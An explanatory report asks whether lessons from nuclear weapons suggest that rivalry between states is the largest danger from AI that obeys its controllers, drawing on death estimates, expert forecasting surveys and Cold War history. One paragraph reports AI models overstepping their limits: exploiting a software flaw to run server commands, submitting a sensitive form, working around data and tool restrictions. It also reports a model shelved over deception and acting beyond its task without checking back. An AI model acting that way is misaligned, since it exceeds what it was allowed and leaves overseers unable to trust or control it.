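# What the nuclear age suggests about the largest risks from AI that obeys its controllers

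## What is being compared, and what does it mean for one risk to dominate?

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in 1945 and dropped two that August, on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other states then built their own arsenals, and for much of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready to fire at each other. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

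*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing artificial intelligence (AI). These works tend to give the same reasons for the comparison: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, both can do good as well as harm, states want both for strategic advantage, and the worst outcomes of either could reach the whole world.

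According to one argument from nuclear history, the main danger was what states might do to each other with weapons that worked as intended. So if AI comes to obey its owners as reliably as those weapons worked, it may be most dangerous in the hands of rival states, and making it obedient would not remove that danger.

The argument can fail in two ways. The nuclear record may not support the ranking, if terrorism or accidents were the larger threat. Or the ranking may be right for nuclear weapons but wrong for AI, which spreads more easily, does economic work, and could replace the soldiers and officials rulers depend on.

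### What obedience assumes

Obedient AI here means AI that reliably does what its controllers want, whatever that is. A controller is the person, company or government whose instructions the AI follows. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. If we assume that AI is obedient, only the problem of controlling people remains.

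Assuming that AI obeys its controllers does not settle who those controllers are. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that governments held nuclear weapons from the start, whereas in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Obedience also does not make controllers agree with one another, so perfectly obedient systems that belong to two hostile governments will serve opposing aims.

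An obedient system can also carry out unwise orders. A missile is still obedient when leaders fire it because of a false radar reading. AI may differ a little, because a controller presumably wants to avoid starting a war by mistake, and a capable system that served that wish could warn that the evidence looked weak, which a warhead can't do. How much this would help depends on whether leaders asked for the system's view and listened to it with only minutes to decide.

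Current systems do not meet the assumption that AI obeys its controllers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which the company's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

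### Five routes to catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) already provides a scheme for classifying the nuclear routes. This survey of nuclear experts and forecasters with strong track records sorts nuclear explosions outside tests by what leaders ordered and what they believed. Its definitions come from *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), a mathematical model of how false alarms could lead the United States or Russia to launch.

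In deliberate use, leaders order an attack and understand the situation correctly. In inadvertent use, leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. In an accidental detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon explodes without an order from leaders. The original paper groups unauthorized launches with accidents, since leaders have lost control of the weapon in either case.

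The last two risks are misuse and power seizure. Misuse is deliberate mass harm by individuals or non-state groups, such as a terrorist attack. Power seizure is a small group's use of a technology to take or keep control of one or more countries without lawful consent. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing power, and AI might work much better.

Assuming that AI obeys its controllers all but rules out an AI counterpart to accidental detonation, because a system that reliably does what its controllers want does not cause a disaster that none of them wanted. Inadvertent use remains possible, as do deliberate use, misuse and power seizure. Nuclear accidents still matter to the comparison because they show how reliable control was over nuclear weapons, which people cite as the model of an obedient technology.

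Inadvertent use is hard to assign to either side of the comparison. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) guesses that a nuclear war would most likely start by accident, but it counts people misunderstanding one another as an accident. Under the definitions above, much of that risk is inadvertent use. How we classify inadvertent use can decide which risk ranks higher. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030, against 1% each for a deliberate and an accidental one, so whichever side includes the inadvertent share comes out ahead.

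Inadvertent use counts here as state war, along with deliberate use, because leaders give the order, the weapons obey it, and the target is another state. The mistake behind inadvertent use is also far more dangerous between enemies who expect an attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the United States and Russia consider launching only if both satellites and radar show an attack, and that in a crisis one of the two is enough. In one version of their model, a mistaken launch outside a crisis is essentially impossible.

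There is a decent case for counting inadvertent use as an accident instead. The trigger may be purely technical, such as a faulty computer chip, and some remedies address both kinds of error. For example, Williams and colleagues asked their participants about a policy under which every nuclear-armed state would review its own risks of inadvertent and accidental use. Readers who find this case more convincing can move the inadvertent share to accidents and check whether state war still ranks first.

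The routes also overlap. Barrett and colleagues include the possibility that one government mistakes a terrorist bomb for an attack by the other, and they count the missile exchange that follows as inadvertent war. Brinkmanship is harder to classify, because a government deliberately raises the risk of an accidental or inadvertent launch to frighten its opponent. Even a true accident during a crisis may therefore be partly a result of policy.

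### Three measures and a formula

Whether one risk dominates depends on how one measures it. The simplest measure is deaths so far. It needs no guesses about probability, but for nuclear weapons used in war it rests on two bombs, which one government dropped three days apart. It also leaves out anything that has not happened yet. A route that killed nobody for eighty years and then killed 200 million people in an afternoon would score zero for those eighty years.

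Near misses provide more evidence. Barrett and colleagues mention false signs of attack caused by weather, wild animals, a faulty chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. But deciding what counts as a near miss takes judgment, and the record favors false alarms. Warning systems generate logs, while a leader who considers a first strike and decides against it may leave no written record. Even for false alarms, the public American data that Barrett and colleagues use cover only 1977 to 1983. The same incident can also support opposite conclusions. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* says that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, may have prevented a nuclear war. That can be read as luck, or as evidence that people in the chain of command are a working safeguard.

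Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. This measure comes closest to what a government should care about when it decides where to spend money and attention, but it is also the hardest to know. By this measure, a rare, enormous event can outrank a frequent, smaller one. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the toll of an attack that kills 1,000 people every year. Surveys that set a high threshold (Williams and colleagues asked about more than 10 million deaths) cover only the rare, enormous events.

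For any one route, expected deaths break down into four factors:

yearly expected deaths = actors able to act × yearly chance that each tries × chance of success × deaths per success

"Success" means that the attack kills people, whether or not the attacker gains anything. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | State war | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Actors able to act | 10 | 1,000 |
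| Yearly chance that each tries | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of success | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per success | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Yearly expected deaths | 450,000 | 1,000 |

State war leads by a factor of 450 in this example, but that lead would disappear if there were thirty times as many capable groups and each were fifteen times as likely to succeed (30 × 15 = 450). This would happen even if no group became keener to attack and no single attack became deadlier. A ranking of risks can therefore change when the factors behind it change, and a new technology can change several of them at once.

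Nobody tries to have an accident, so for accidental detonation the formula's yearly chance of trying becomes the yearly chance that some holder's safeguards fail. For inadvertent use, it becomes the yearly chance that leaders see a convincing false alarm and launch in response. Barrett and colleagues split that chance into how often false alarms occur, how often they reach the leaders, and how often leaders then decide to launch.

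Because war takes two sides, the danger can also grow faster than the number of actors. Ten states make 45 possible pairs of opponents and twenty make 190, although most pairs have no quarrel. The factors affect each other too. Fear of retaliation makes a state less likely to attack, but the arsenals that create this fear also raise the number of deaths if deterrence fails. Someone who considers only the low chance of an attack, or only the size of the arsenals, will get the product badly wrong.

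Deaths are a poor measure of how bad a seizure of power would be. A coup will usually rank low by that measure, but it might still leave a country under a government that nobody can remove for generations.

### What one case can prove

Many critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. For example, they note that enriching uranium to bomb grade marks a fairly clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

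Hatz answers that most uses of the analogy do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. In the works she reviewed, the nuclear case supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry as well as how it resembles it. It also supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed, and some of those works conclude from this that rivals will reject any AI agreement that seems to lock in one country's lead. Finally, the nuclear case makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once discussed equally ambitious ones.

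That defence is persuasive for those three uses, but it does not cover the argument that state war will be the largest danger from obedient AI because it was the largest nuclear danger. That argument applies a conclusion about one technology to another, so it depends heavily on the two being similar, at least in whatever made state war the largest nuclear danger.

Hatz also reports two objections from the scholars she reviewed. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the nuclear age is a single case, with possible biases in the surviving record. Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with more cautious leaders or cheaper bombs. The single case does contain many states, crises and accidents, which allow some comparisons. But the crises and accidents all happened under the same few governments and the same rivalry, so they are weaker evidence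 than the same number of independent cases would be.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence about how likely one is in a given year. If the yearly chance is p, and the years are independent, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − p)<sup>81</sup>. That is about 92% if p is 1 in 1,000 and about 44% if p is 1 in 100. This record fits both values fairly well, although the higher one implies ten times as many expected deaths.

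A single case can refute a general claim much more easily than it can prove one. If states kept firm control of their nuclear weapons and still came close to destroying each other, then control over a dangerous technology is not enough to make it safe. But the nuclear case cannot show that rival states will be the largest danger from every technology that obeys its owners, because that depends on why they were the largest danger from nuclear weapons. If the reason was mutual fear, obedient AI could create the same danger, since each side would still have to guess what the other intended. If it was more the difficulty of making a bomb, which kept almost everyone except states from having one, the ranking may not hold for a technology that people can copy.

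## Which nuclear risk has done the most harm, and which do forecasters fear most?

Most deaths from nuclear weapons came from the 1945 attacks on Japan and from radiation from nuclear tests. Accidents at weapons production sites have killed far fewer people. No weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon.

### Deaths by route

Nobody knows exactly how many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published figures cluster around two totals. US government and military teams estimated about 110,000 deaths in the 1940s. In the 1970s, Japanese and other scientists added groups that the first counts had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced laborers, and reached about 210,000. The gap comes largely from different assumptions about how many people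 were in the cities when the bombs fell, so Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals.

Nuclear testing has probably killed a similar number of people already, and most of its victims may not have been born yet. Between 1945 and 1980, five countries exploded bombs in the open air with a combined force equal to 440 million tons of conventional explosive. The explosions spread radioactive debris around the world and turned some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of 5,700 years.

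Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, estimates the toll from carbon-14 by multiplying the total radiation dose by the risk of cancer per unit of dose. A United Nations scientific committee put the dose, added up over everyone who will ever receive part of it, at 26 million person-sieverts (the sievert measures radiation by the harm it is likely to do to the body). The US National Academies put the risk at 5% to 20% per sievert. Together these give 1.3 million to 5.2 million cancers over thousands of years. If about half are fatal, as the Academies estimated for this mix of cancers, that makes roughly 650,000 to 2.6 million deaths.

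About 90% of the carbon-14 dose will arrive after 2050. Shorter-lived debris adds another 4 million person-sieverts, most of which people have already received. The same risk figures imply 100,000 to 400,000 deaths from this debris. *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, from Norwegian People's Aid, similarly says that hundreds of thousands of people have already died because of the tests. The charity expects at least two million cancer deaths in the long run and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) adds these together for its headline figure of at least four million premature deaths.

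These numbers depend on an assumption that nobody can check directly, which is that a tiny dose carries a proportionally tiny risk. Spread over the whole world, the extra cancers are too few to show up against the cancers that people get anyway. Better treatment could also save many of the future victims, and the carbon that people release by burning fossil fuels dilutes the carbon-14 and lowers the dose. Nearer the test sites the evidence is more direct. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, a study of people living around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, cites earlier research in which deaths from solid cancers rose with the dose people had received.<br>

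The newer data in *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* support the same conclusion. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) estimates about 17,000 cancer deaths from test fallout in the United States.

These deaths came from the arms race, not from war. Leaders ordered the tests and the bombs mostly worked, so tighter control over the weapons would not have prevented the deaths. In 1961 and 1962, while they confronted each other over Berlin and then Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 264 megatons, 60% of the total ever exploded in the atmosphere. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that some of the tests were unnecessary, but according to von Hippel, Khrushchev believed that Soviet deterrence needed them. Testing therefore fits none of the five routes, but it has more in common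 with state war than with terrorism or accidents, because rivalry between states drove it.

Producing the weapons also killed people. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) describes two accidents at weapons production sites within two weeks of each other in 1957. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak complex in the Urals (the Kyshtym accident), and the authorities evacuated 10,000 people. A reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, and officials banned the sale of milk from an area of 500 square kilometers. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge its accident until 1989, and Britain kept its official inquiry classified until 1988.

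The death counts are correspondingly uncertain. Estimates for Kyshtym start at about 200. For Windscale, an EBSCO reference article describes a 2007 study that raised the expected number of cancers from 200 to 240. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports five thyroid cancers among 4,709 people who were born in the more contaminated areas near Windscale and were small children at the time. That rate was slightly lower than in the rest of the county, though with so few cases the study could have missed a modest increase. Mayak also discharged waste into the Techa River for years. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites an analysis that links about 20 of 50 leukemia deaths along the river to radiation.

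| Route | Deaths so far | Total including future deaths | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 110,000 to 210,000 | Not estimated here | Wellerstein |
| Atmospheric testing | Hundreds of thousands | About 650,000 to 4 million | von Hippel; Norwegian People's Aid |
| Accidents in weapons production | Perhaps hundreds | Uncertain, but far below testing | EBSCO; McNally and colleagues |
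| Accidental detonation | 0 | 0 | No such event |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0 | 0 | No such event |

The lower figure for testing covers only cancers from carbon-14, while the higher one includes heart attacks and strokes.

### A short record of rare events

States and their rivalry account for nearly all the deaths so far. But the two zeros in the table are much weaker evidence than they look. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* years, the data are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 3/*n*, or 3.7% for 81 years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, reports that some participants in its 2022 tournament applied this rule to nuclear catastrophe.

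Suppose that a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and a nuclear war 100 million. If each had a 3.7% chance of happening in a given year, the bomb would mean 3,700 expected deaths a year and the war 3.7 million. The record since 1945 does not rule out either figure. The very worst wars would also have left few people alive to record the deaths.

Even counting past uses of nuclear weapons is difficult. Some of the tournament's participants treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one use, some as two, and some excluded them because the Second World War was so unusual. One team noted that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, doubt that the 1945 case helps much, partly because Japan did not know the weapons existed, so nobody could have used the threat of them to make it surrender.

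People who took part in the same crisis do not agree on the risk either. President John F. Kennedy said soon after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than 1 in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks either number is still arguable, even with everything historians have since learned. If the war had killed 100 million people, Bundy's upper figure would mean a million expected deaths from a single crisis, about five times the higher estimate of deaths from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kennedy's would mean at least 33 million. The table does not include any of these expected deaths.

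### Expected deaths from war and terrorism

Since the record can't settle the matter, the alternative is to ask people for probabilities. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, handed out an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give the median answers for disasters before 2100:

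| Deaths before 2100 | All nuclear wars | All acts of nuclear terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| At least 1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 0.03% |

The participants thought war only twice as likely as terrorism to kill a million people, but ten times as likely to kill a billion. These answers allow a rough calculation of expected deaths. If we count every disaster in the first row as killing exactly a million people, and every disaster in the second as killing exactly a billion, we get a floor, because most such disasters would kill more than the minimum:

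war: 1 million × (30% − 10%) + 1 billion × 10% ≈ 100 million

terrorism: 1 million × (15% − 1%) + 1 billion × 1% ≈ 10 million

The subtraction prevents the billion-death disasters from counting twice. Including extinction, with a world population of 8 billion, raises the floors to about 170 million and 12 million. (Strictly, one should do this for each participant and then take the median, since medians don't subtract neatly. The result is good enough for a ratio of about ten.)

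Almost all of the 10 million expected deaths from terrorism come from the 1% chance of a billion deaths. It is hard to see how a terrorist group could kill a billion people with nuclear weapons unless its attack set off a war between states. Participants who had that in mind were describing inadvertent or deliberate war with a terrorist trigger. Others may have been reluctant to write a number below 1%. In either case, the survey probably overstates terrorism's share, and participants may have actually expected war to kill more than ten times as many people as terrorism.

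Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and their participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was more careful. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and tried to persuade one another. They included 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median among 13 nuclear experts was 8%. For a population of 8 billion, these figures imply at least 32 million and 64 million expected deaths, which is not far from the 2008 minimum for nuclear war.

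In the same tournament, a smaller group estimated how likely each state, and non-state groups as a whole, were to be the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed country or one of its allies by 2030. The median superforecaster gave Russia 1% and all non-state groups together 0.02%. The medians for all states add up to about 2.2%, roughly a hundred times the figure for non-state groups. Nuclear experts gave non-state groups an even lower figure, but only four or five experts answered, so it deserves little weight. Some participants thought terrorists could not plausibly get a weapon, or the ability to use one, without a state's help.

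The 2022 forecasters saw a much wider gap between the risk from states and the risk from terrorists than the 2008 group did. This is partly because the 2022 exercise looked eight years ahead and the 2008 one looked 92. Attitudes had probably changed too, since fear of nuclear terrorism was strong in the years after September 11, 2001. Scouras collected individual estimates from that decade of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, and they range from under 1% to about 90%.

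### Deliberate attack, false alarm or accident?

The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, has the most detail on how a catastrophe might happen. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, but the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. A separate group of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

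Participants also estimated the chance of various events by 2030, and said how much they would raise or lower their forecast of catastrophe if they knew that a given event would happen. The table gives the median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: change in forecast | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1.0% | ×4 | 0.5% | ×6.7 |
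| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | ×3 | 0.1% | ×3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1.0% | ×1 | 0.05% | ×1 |
| Non-state group acquires a weapon | 1% | ×2 | 0.3% | ×1.8 |

Experts rated inadvertent use about as likely as deliberate use. The difference between their estimates of 1.3% and 1.0% isn't meaningful, because the middle half of the answers for both events ran from 0.1% to 10%. Superforecasters, however, thought a deliberate attack was five times as likely as an inadvertent one.

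Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of answer. Multiplying the chance of an event by the factor by which it changes the forecast gives the share of all catastrophe risk that lies in futures where the event happens. For the median expert, that share is 4% for deliberate detonation by 2030, 3.9% for inadvertent detonation, 2% for acquisition by a non-state group, and 1% for accidental detonation. The 1% is what we would expect if accidental detonation had no bearing on the risk. For superforecasters the shares are about 3.4%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.05%, in the same order. All the shares are small because most of the years to 2045 come after 2030, and they are rough because each multiplies medians from separate questions.

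This report counts inadvertent use as state war, and on that count state war leads clearly among both superforecasters and experts. Counting it as an accident instead would hardly change the superforecasters' ranking, because deliberate use alone makes up most of their risk. The experts' risk, however, would then split almost evenly between deliberate attack and accidents of all kinds, with nearly all of the accident share coming from leaders ordering a launch by mistake.

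People seem less worried about the consequences of a truly accidental detonation than one might expect. The median participant in both groups would not change their forecast after one, and roughly 15% would lower it because they thought the explosion might shock governments into reducing the danger. If a terrorist group had a bomb, the median expert would about double their forecast. That is a considerable increase, given that a single bomb could hardly kill 10 million people directly.

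Possible wars between states affected the forecasts more than possible terrorist acts. The median expert saw a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people by 2030, which would roughly triple the median forecast of catastrophe. The experts who answered questions about China put the chance that it would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and said an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. By the same arithmetic as before, more than half of the catastrophe risk lies in futures where China invades Taiwan by 2030. The invasion would not necessarily cause all of that risk. It would also be evidence that relations between China and the United States had gone badly, and forecasters would raise their estimates for that reason too.

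The survey's design somewhat favors war, partly because of its high threshold. Also, when participants were asked which conflict would most likely cause a catastrophe, they could choose from five pairs of hostile states or alliances, but terrorism could only go under "other". Policy experts who have spent years studying deterrence between states may also find it easier to imagine deterrence failing.

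Of the policies in the survey, experts most favored a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%. National reviews of the risks of inadvertent and accidental use came next, at 20%. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar page that presents the same 5% and 1% medians, adds that participants thought promises never to strike first were less important. These preferences make sense if much of the danger comes from leaders misreading each other.

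The best-known forecast from the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine reached a similar conclusion. For *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, the forecasting website Metaculus asked 13 people with excellent forecasting records in March 2022 about the rest of that year. Their median probability of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with each side launching at least 100 warheads, was 0.35%. They thought the most likely path was an accident or a response to a false alarm. They mainly described a premature counterattack, so most of this risk is inadvertent use.

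The forecasters started from two serious false alarms in 50 years, or a 4% chance of one each year. If false alarms accounted for the whole 0.35%, leaders would have to launch in response to about one in eleven of them. That rate is high, given that leaders have never yet launched over a false alarm, but the forecasters thought one would be more dangerous than usual while Russia and the West were so close to fighting. They put the chance of the other main path, a clash between Russian and NATO troops that escalated into nuclear war, well below 0.25%.

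### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree far more than their median estimates suggest. In 2024, Kwong and her colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each crisis began in 2029 with 25 deaths. The participants, 36 experts in all, estimated the chance that it would escalate to 100 more deaths, then to a nuclear alert, a nuclear explosion in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state.

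For one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of that final step differed by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>. Kwong and colleagues calculate that if the crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimates would imply an all-out nuclear war after 11 seconds on average, and another's would imply an average wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. They point out that participants who gave the smallest numbers probably all meant "practically never", so the differences between those numbers aren't meaningful. Still, the estimates varied too much for the workshops to show whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China. Nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than the professional forecasters.

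This makes such forecasts nearly worthless as estimates of the level of risk, and nobody should plan as though 5% by 2045 were a measurement. They may be more useful for ranking risks. If pessimists give high figures for both war and terrorism and optimists give low figures for both, they can disagree a great deal about each risk while agreeing on which is larger. But the available surveys mostly publish medians, so it is hard to check how often individuals ranked terrorism above war. Forecasters can also share the same wrong assumption, in which case their agreement on a ranking would prove little.

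In about two-thirds of cases, workshop participants' estimates implied that a nuclear conflict would most likely stop after the first regional use, less likely continue to use by the United States, and least likely reach an attack on a US state. If they are right, many nuclear wars would be smaller than the full exchanges that most discussions focus on, and would probably kill fewer people. Participants disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

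### Nuclear winter

The largest uncertainty about how many people a nuclear war would kill is its effect on the climate. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight long enough to cool the surface and ruin harvests. Most victims of this nuclear winter would die of hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. Scouras thinks that if many cities burned, the famine could kill more people worldwide than the blast, radiation and fallout together.

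Scientists disagree about how likely this is. Nobody can test the models, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, in what season, and how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. Some people also suspect the researchers' motives, because several of them have campaigned for arms control. One team of forecasters observed that the findings could also have prompted the campaigning, since a scientist who finds that nuclear war could starve the world has a good reason to start.

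This dispute probably explains much of the gap between experts and superforecasters on the worst outcomes. In the tournament, nuclear experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at twice the superforecasters' figure, but their estimate for human extinction was more than seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%). The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have differed more about what a nuclear war would do to the climate than about whether one would happen. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth, although he accepts that billions could die.

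Nuclear winter could also affect how likely a war is. According to Scouras, the US Department of Defense leaves it out of its war planning and argues that, if it is real, it helps deterrence by making nuclear war more frightening. That would lower the chance of a deliberate attack by a leader who believed the science, but it would do much less to prevent inadvertent use.

Nuclear winter would multiply the deaths from a war that burns many cities but add almost nothing to the deaths from a single terrorist bomb. In the 2008 survey, nearly all of the 100 million expected deaths from war came from disasters that kill at least a billion people, and it is hard for a war to kill that many without either famine or a huge number of weapons aimed at cities. So someone who thinks nuclear winter is unlikely should expect a smaller gap between the deaths from war and from terrorism.

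Nuclear war would probably still lead terrorism in expected deaths, however. The highest estimate of nuclear terrorism that Scouras lists is a 20% chance each year of an attack on an American or European city. At 100,000 deaths per attack, that implies 20,000 expected deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people without changing the climate would match this at a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, and one that killed 2 billion through famine would match it at 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war with more than 10 million deaths at 1% by 2045, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. Terrorism could still cause more expected deaths if the typical war killed close to 10 million people, but only with the 20% estimate, which dates from 2007. At 20% a year, the chance of no attack between then and 2026 would have been under 2%.

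## Why did states that controlled their weapons still race and come close to war?

Firm control over its own weapons doesn't help a state know what a rival intends. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were afraid in large part because each assumed that the other's missiles would work as ordered.

### Two cautious states

When one state takes steps to defend itself, it makes others less safe, so they arm too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) used simple games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to show how this can happen even when nobody wants to attack. In the table below, states A and B each decide whether to hold back or arm. Each cell shows the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The values are invented.

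| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, because weapons are expensive and neither wants to conquer the other, but each fears being unarmed against an armed rival. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, being the only one armed at 3, both arming at 2, and being the only one unarmed at 1. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. So A should hold back only if p is above one half. If being the only one unarmed would be a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 1, p has to be above 6/7, or about 86%. B faces the same choice and knows that A has doubts, which gives B another reason to arm.

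Reassurance can in principle solve this problem, but not if one state actually wants superiority. If arming alone were worth 5 to A instead of 3, A would do better to arm regardless of what B did.

Once both sides have armed, a similar fear can push them towards war. Suppose an enemy attack would kill 80 million of a country's people, but only 30 million if the country struck first and destroyed most of the enemy's weapons on the ground. If its leaders cared only about their own people, they would do better to strike first if they thought the chance of an attack was above 30/80, or 37.5%. The enemy's leaders can do the same arithmetic, so each side has to worry about how worried the other is. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A false alarm is so dangerous in a crisis because it can push one side's estimate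 of the chance of attack above the point where striking first seems better.

### The attempt to prevent the race

In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in a memo that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). They thought other countries could catch up within four years and proposed sharing the basic science under international inspection.

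Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on a new United Nations commission, presented the official American offer in June 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

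The order of the steps in Baruch's plan favored Washington. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States did not have to reveal anything comparable at that point. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that his own government wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal favored Moscow. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, when only the United States had any. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

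Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to foreign spying on a scale it considered a threat to its survival. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb and thought he could catch up. Forty years later the Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project.

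American support was also weak. Many policymakers wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and the industrial skill. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American one, almost exactly as Bush and Conant had predicted.

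Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Baruch wasted much of his effort on the veto, which would have meant little once an agreement had broken down, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator would have succeeded. The security dilemma only partly explains the failure. Inspection was a real problem for both sides, but Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so the judgment about Stalin is less certain than the one about Washington.

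### Secrecy and the missile gap

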